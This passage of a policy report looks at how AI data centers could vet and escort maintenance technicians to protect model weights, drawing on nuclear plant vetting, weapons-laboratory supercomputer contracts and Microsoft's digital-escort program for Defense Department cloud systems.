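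The nuclear industry built this system on federal law as well as private agreement. A federal rule requires every plant to take part, allows for psychological testing, and makes plants share their findings. The law also gives plants access to FBI criminal records. AI companies would need similar legal backing, especially in California, and vendors would need some assurance that one customer's mistake wouldn't end an employee's career. Nevo's proposal for federal screening of sensitive AI jobs, which cites nuclear plants as a precedent, is therefore more realistic than asking companies to copy the system on their own.

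Nuclear plants also prepare for a different threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attack they must be able to resist as coming mainly from groups other than governments. Plants report the people they approve to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the terrorist watch list, but the rule does not require a search of intelligence files for links to a foreign spy service.

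The low number of known attacks at nuclear plants is also weaker evidence about how to protect an AI company's model weights than about how to protect its chillers. Sabotage usually breaks something, so plants eventually notice it. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the company might never learn of the theft.

Nuclear-style vetting would suit technicians who service power and cooling equipment and those who repair servers that hold no readable data. For custodians who can reach the weights, it would be a good start, but the government would have to add a check for foreign intelligence ties.

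Vetting also doesn't increase the supply of skilled workers. *Is a nuclear maintenance crisis looming?* (nuclear-news, 2026) cites a survey of engineers, operators and maintenance teams in the United States and Canada. More than two-thirds of respondents named a shortage of qualified contractors as one of the two problems most likely to prolong an outage or delay a restart. AI campuses would recruit from some of the same trades.

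### Vendor staff at the weapons laboratories

Classified supercomputers resemble AI data centers more than reactors do. In 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico invited bids for a new machine, ATS-5, for a building that requires a Q clearance. The laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) shows what it wanted from the vendor, though the final contract may differ.

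The vendor must obtain clearances for its permanent on-site support staff. Uncleared US citizens, or people with the lower L clearance, may help install the machine, but the vendor must arrange and pay for outside security escorts. This is a sensible incentive because the vendor decides how many uncleared specialists to send, and paying for escorts gives it a reason to send fewer of them or get them cleared. Noncitizens aren't mentioned as an option.

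The laboratory asked for two maintenance plans and could choose either or neither. Under one, the vendor provides support around the clock and must have someone on site within four hours of a request for a hardware repair. Under the other, the vendor works nine hours a day on weekdays and trains the laboratory's staff, with manuals and written procedures, to make repairs at other times. With the second plan, the laboratory would get slower help from the vendor but depend on it less. The laboratory also asked for prices for an option to have four software analysts with Q clearances work there for four years.

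Spare parts reduce the pressure to let a technician in quickly. The vendor must keep enough parts on site for two weeks of normal repairs, and add more at its own expense if parts fail faster than expected. It must also keep spare servers equal to at least 1 percent of the machine. For the gigawatt campus described earlier, that would be 625 servers, enough for about a month of faults in the low case of 20 a day but only two days in the high case of 309. At the high rate, the campus would need either a much larger stock or a fast repair shop.

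Los Alamos also asked for a separate small cluster where staff can test spares and diagnose faulty servers. The vendor may not put a suspect part back into the main machine to see whether it fails again. This rule is meant to improve reliability, but it also helps with security because much of the slow, exploratory diagnostic work happens away from the running system. Other requirements make repairs easier to check. Serial numbers must be visible without taking a server apart, or readable from the management console, and bidders must explain how staff can compare the running system with its approved configuration at any time.

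An earlier purchase relied less on clearances. In 2020 the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, sought bids for a series of ordinary computing clusters. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020), repair staff would need only a standard badge for people without clearances, valid for between a day and a year. The laboratory didn't expect to require L or Q clearances. The answers to bidders don't explain whether technicians would enter classified rooms or repair equipment that laboratory staff had already taken out, so they don't prove that uncleared technicians work on live classified systems.

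The laboratories had stricter rules for returning parts than for issuing badges. They would return failed memory modules, but not storage that might hold user data, passwords or system settings. They told bidders that this could include motherboards, network cards and the small controllers that manage a server remotely, as well as drives. Before returning any such part, a laboratory needed a statement of what it could store, and its security staff had to approve the steps for erasing it. The laboratories said they preferred to return as many parts as security allowed. An AI company could ask its suppliers for the same statements before signing a contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

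The laboratories have run classified machines with vendor help for decades, which suggests the approach is workable. But nobody publishes how many escorts the laboratories use or how often something goes wrong, and their machines are much smaller than a gigawatt campus. Bidders had to keep ATS-5 under 20 megawatts, a fiftieth of the campus's power. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the largest machines, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, less than a tenth of the 500,000 assumed for the campus.

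### Microsoft's digital escorts

On 15 July 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley, 2025), the first report that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. These systems held sensitive data below the classified level. The department required people handling such data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft used Americans as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

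An engineer in China would describe a job, such as changing a firewall or fixing a bug, and supply the commands. A US citizen with a security clearance, called a digital escort, then entered them into the government system. Despite their clearances, escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the engineers were asking for. Some were veterans who had little programming experience and were paid not much more than the minimum wage.

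Microsoft's escorts controlled the keyboard, the safeguard suggested earlier for a vendor technician configuring a switch. This helps only if the escort can recognize a bad command. A script with a harmless name could copy a password file or open a hidden connection, and an escort who couldn't read the script would enter it like any other.

Microsoft defended the arrangement by pointing to Lockbox, an additional internal review used to determine whether a request is safe. *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department* (Dudley, 2025) reports that Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it tested candidates' technical skills in interviews and trained them. These safeguards may have stopped some bad requests. But a reviewer who approves a job's purpose doesn't necessarily read every command in it, and a general interview can't show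 whether someone understands a particular database or firewall.

Microsoft also said it had told the government. ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of China or foreign engineers. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the department received only a vague description of the escorts. The practice lasted about a decade, under three presidents, without Pentagon officials noticing. Yet Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department* recounts how a ProPublica researcher found patents on the escort idea by searching the patent office's website for "Microsoft" and "escort".

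There appears to be no public evidence that an engineer in China used this access for an attack, but that isn't very reassuring because the escorts were the people best placed to see one.

### What the government changed

Within three days of the first story, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems and ordered a review. In August he called the practice a breach of trust and announced an audit.

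The department's policy was narrower than Hegseth's statement. Microsoft also had engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere working on the Pentagon's cloud, and ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025) reports that the department left open the possibility of using foreign engineers with digital escorts. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) describes the formal change that followed in September. Congress then added a ban to the annual defense policy law, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The ban covers people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and applies to both direct and indirect access.

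Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had also used similar escorts in a cloud service for federal agencies outside the military. It was considering the same change for those customers, but wouldn't say whether it would keep using escorts or what would replace the engineers in China.

Banning engineers by country addresses a real danger, because Chinese law gives officials broad power to demand data. But an engineer in a friendly country may also work for a foreign intelligence service or make a serious mistake, and the ban doesn't help an escort who can't understand the commands catch either problem. NIST's control on maintenance staff already required supervisors to be technically competent. If ProPublica's account is right, many of the escorts didn't meet that standard, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked.

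An AI company that follows only the ban could repeat the problem on its own campus if, for example, a US citizen from a pump manufacturer dictated commands to a guard.

### Making escorted maintenance work

Sites should first limit what the technician can reach, because that makes every later step easier. If staff move a failed server to a separate test cluster and remove its storage, an uncleared specialist can work on it all day with little chance of reaching model weights. The escort has to keep the specialist in the test room and control what goes back to the data hall. In contrast, Microsoft's engineers worked on live systems, where a single bad command could do immediate harm unless the escort spotted it in time.

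Another person should also be able to check the work. The serial-number and firmware checks described earlier make this possible for hardware. For software, a second engineer can read the script beforehand and run it on a test system. If a change is too urgent or complicated for this, the site's own cleared engineers should make it, with the vendor advising by phone and without seeing any protected data.

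Escorts need enough skill to handle whatever risk remains, and sites should test that skill directly. Nuclear plants test their drug-testing laboratories in a similar way, sending each at least ten disguised samples a quarter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that these samples reveal poor work every year, including positive samples that laboratories marked as negative. An AI company could ask technicians to depart from the approved procedure in harmless ways and record how often escorts notice. Ten trials would be a small test, since an escort team that misses one departure in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all ten. With 20 trials, the chance of catching them all falls to about 0.3 percent.

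A site needs enough skilled escorts that managers aren't tempted to send whoever is free. Spare machines help as much as extra staff, because they let the site postpone a repair until the right escort is available. Without spares or enough skilled escorts, managers have to either leave chips idle or let someone unqualified watch the job. The company should decide in writing which to do before the first urgent failure, and give the escort the authority to refuse.
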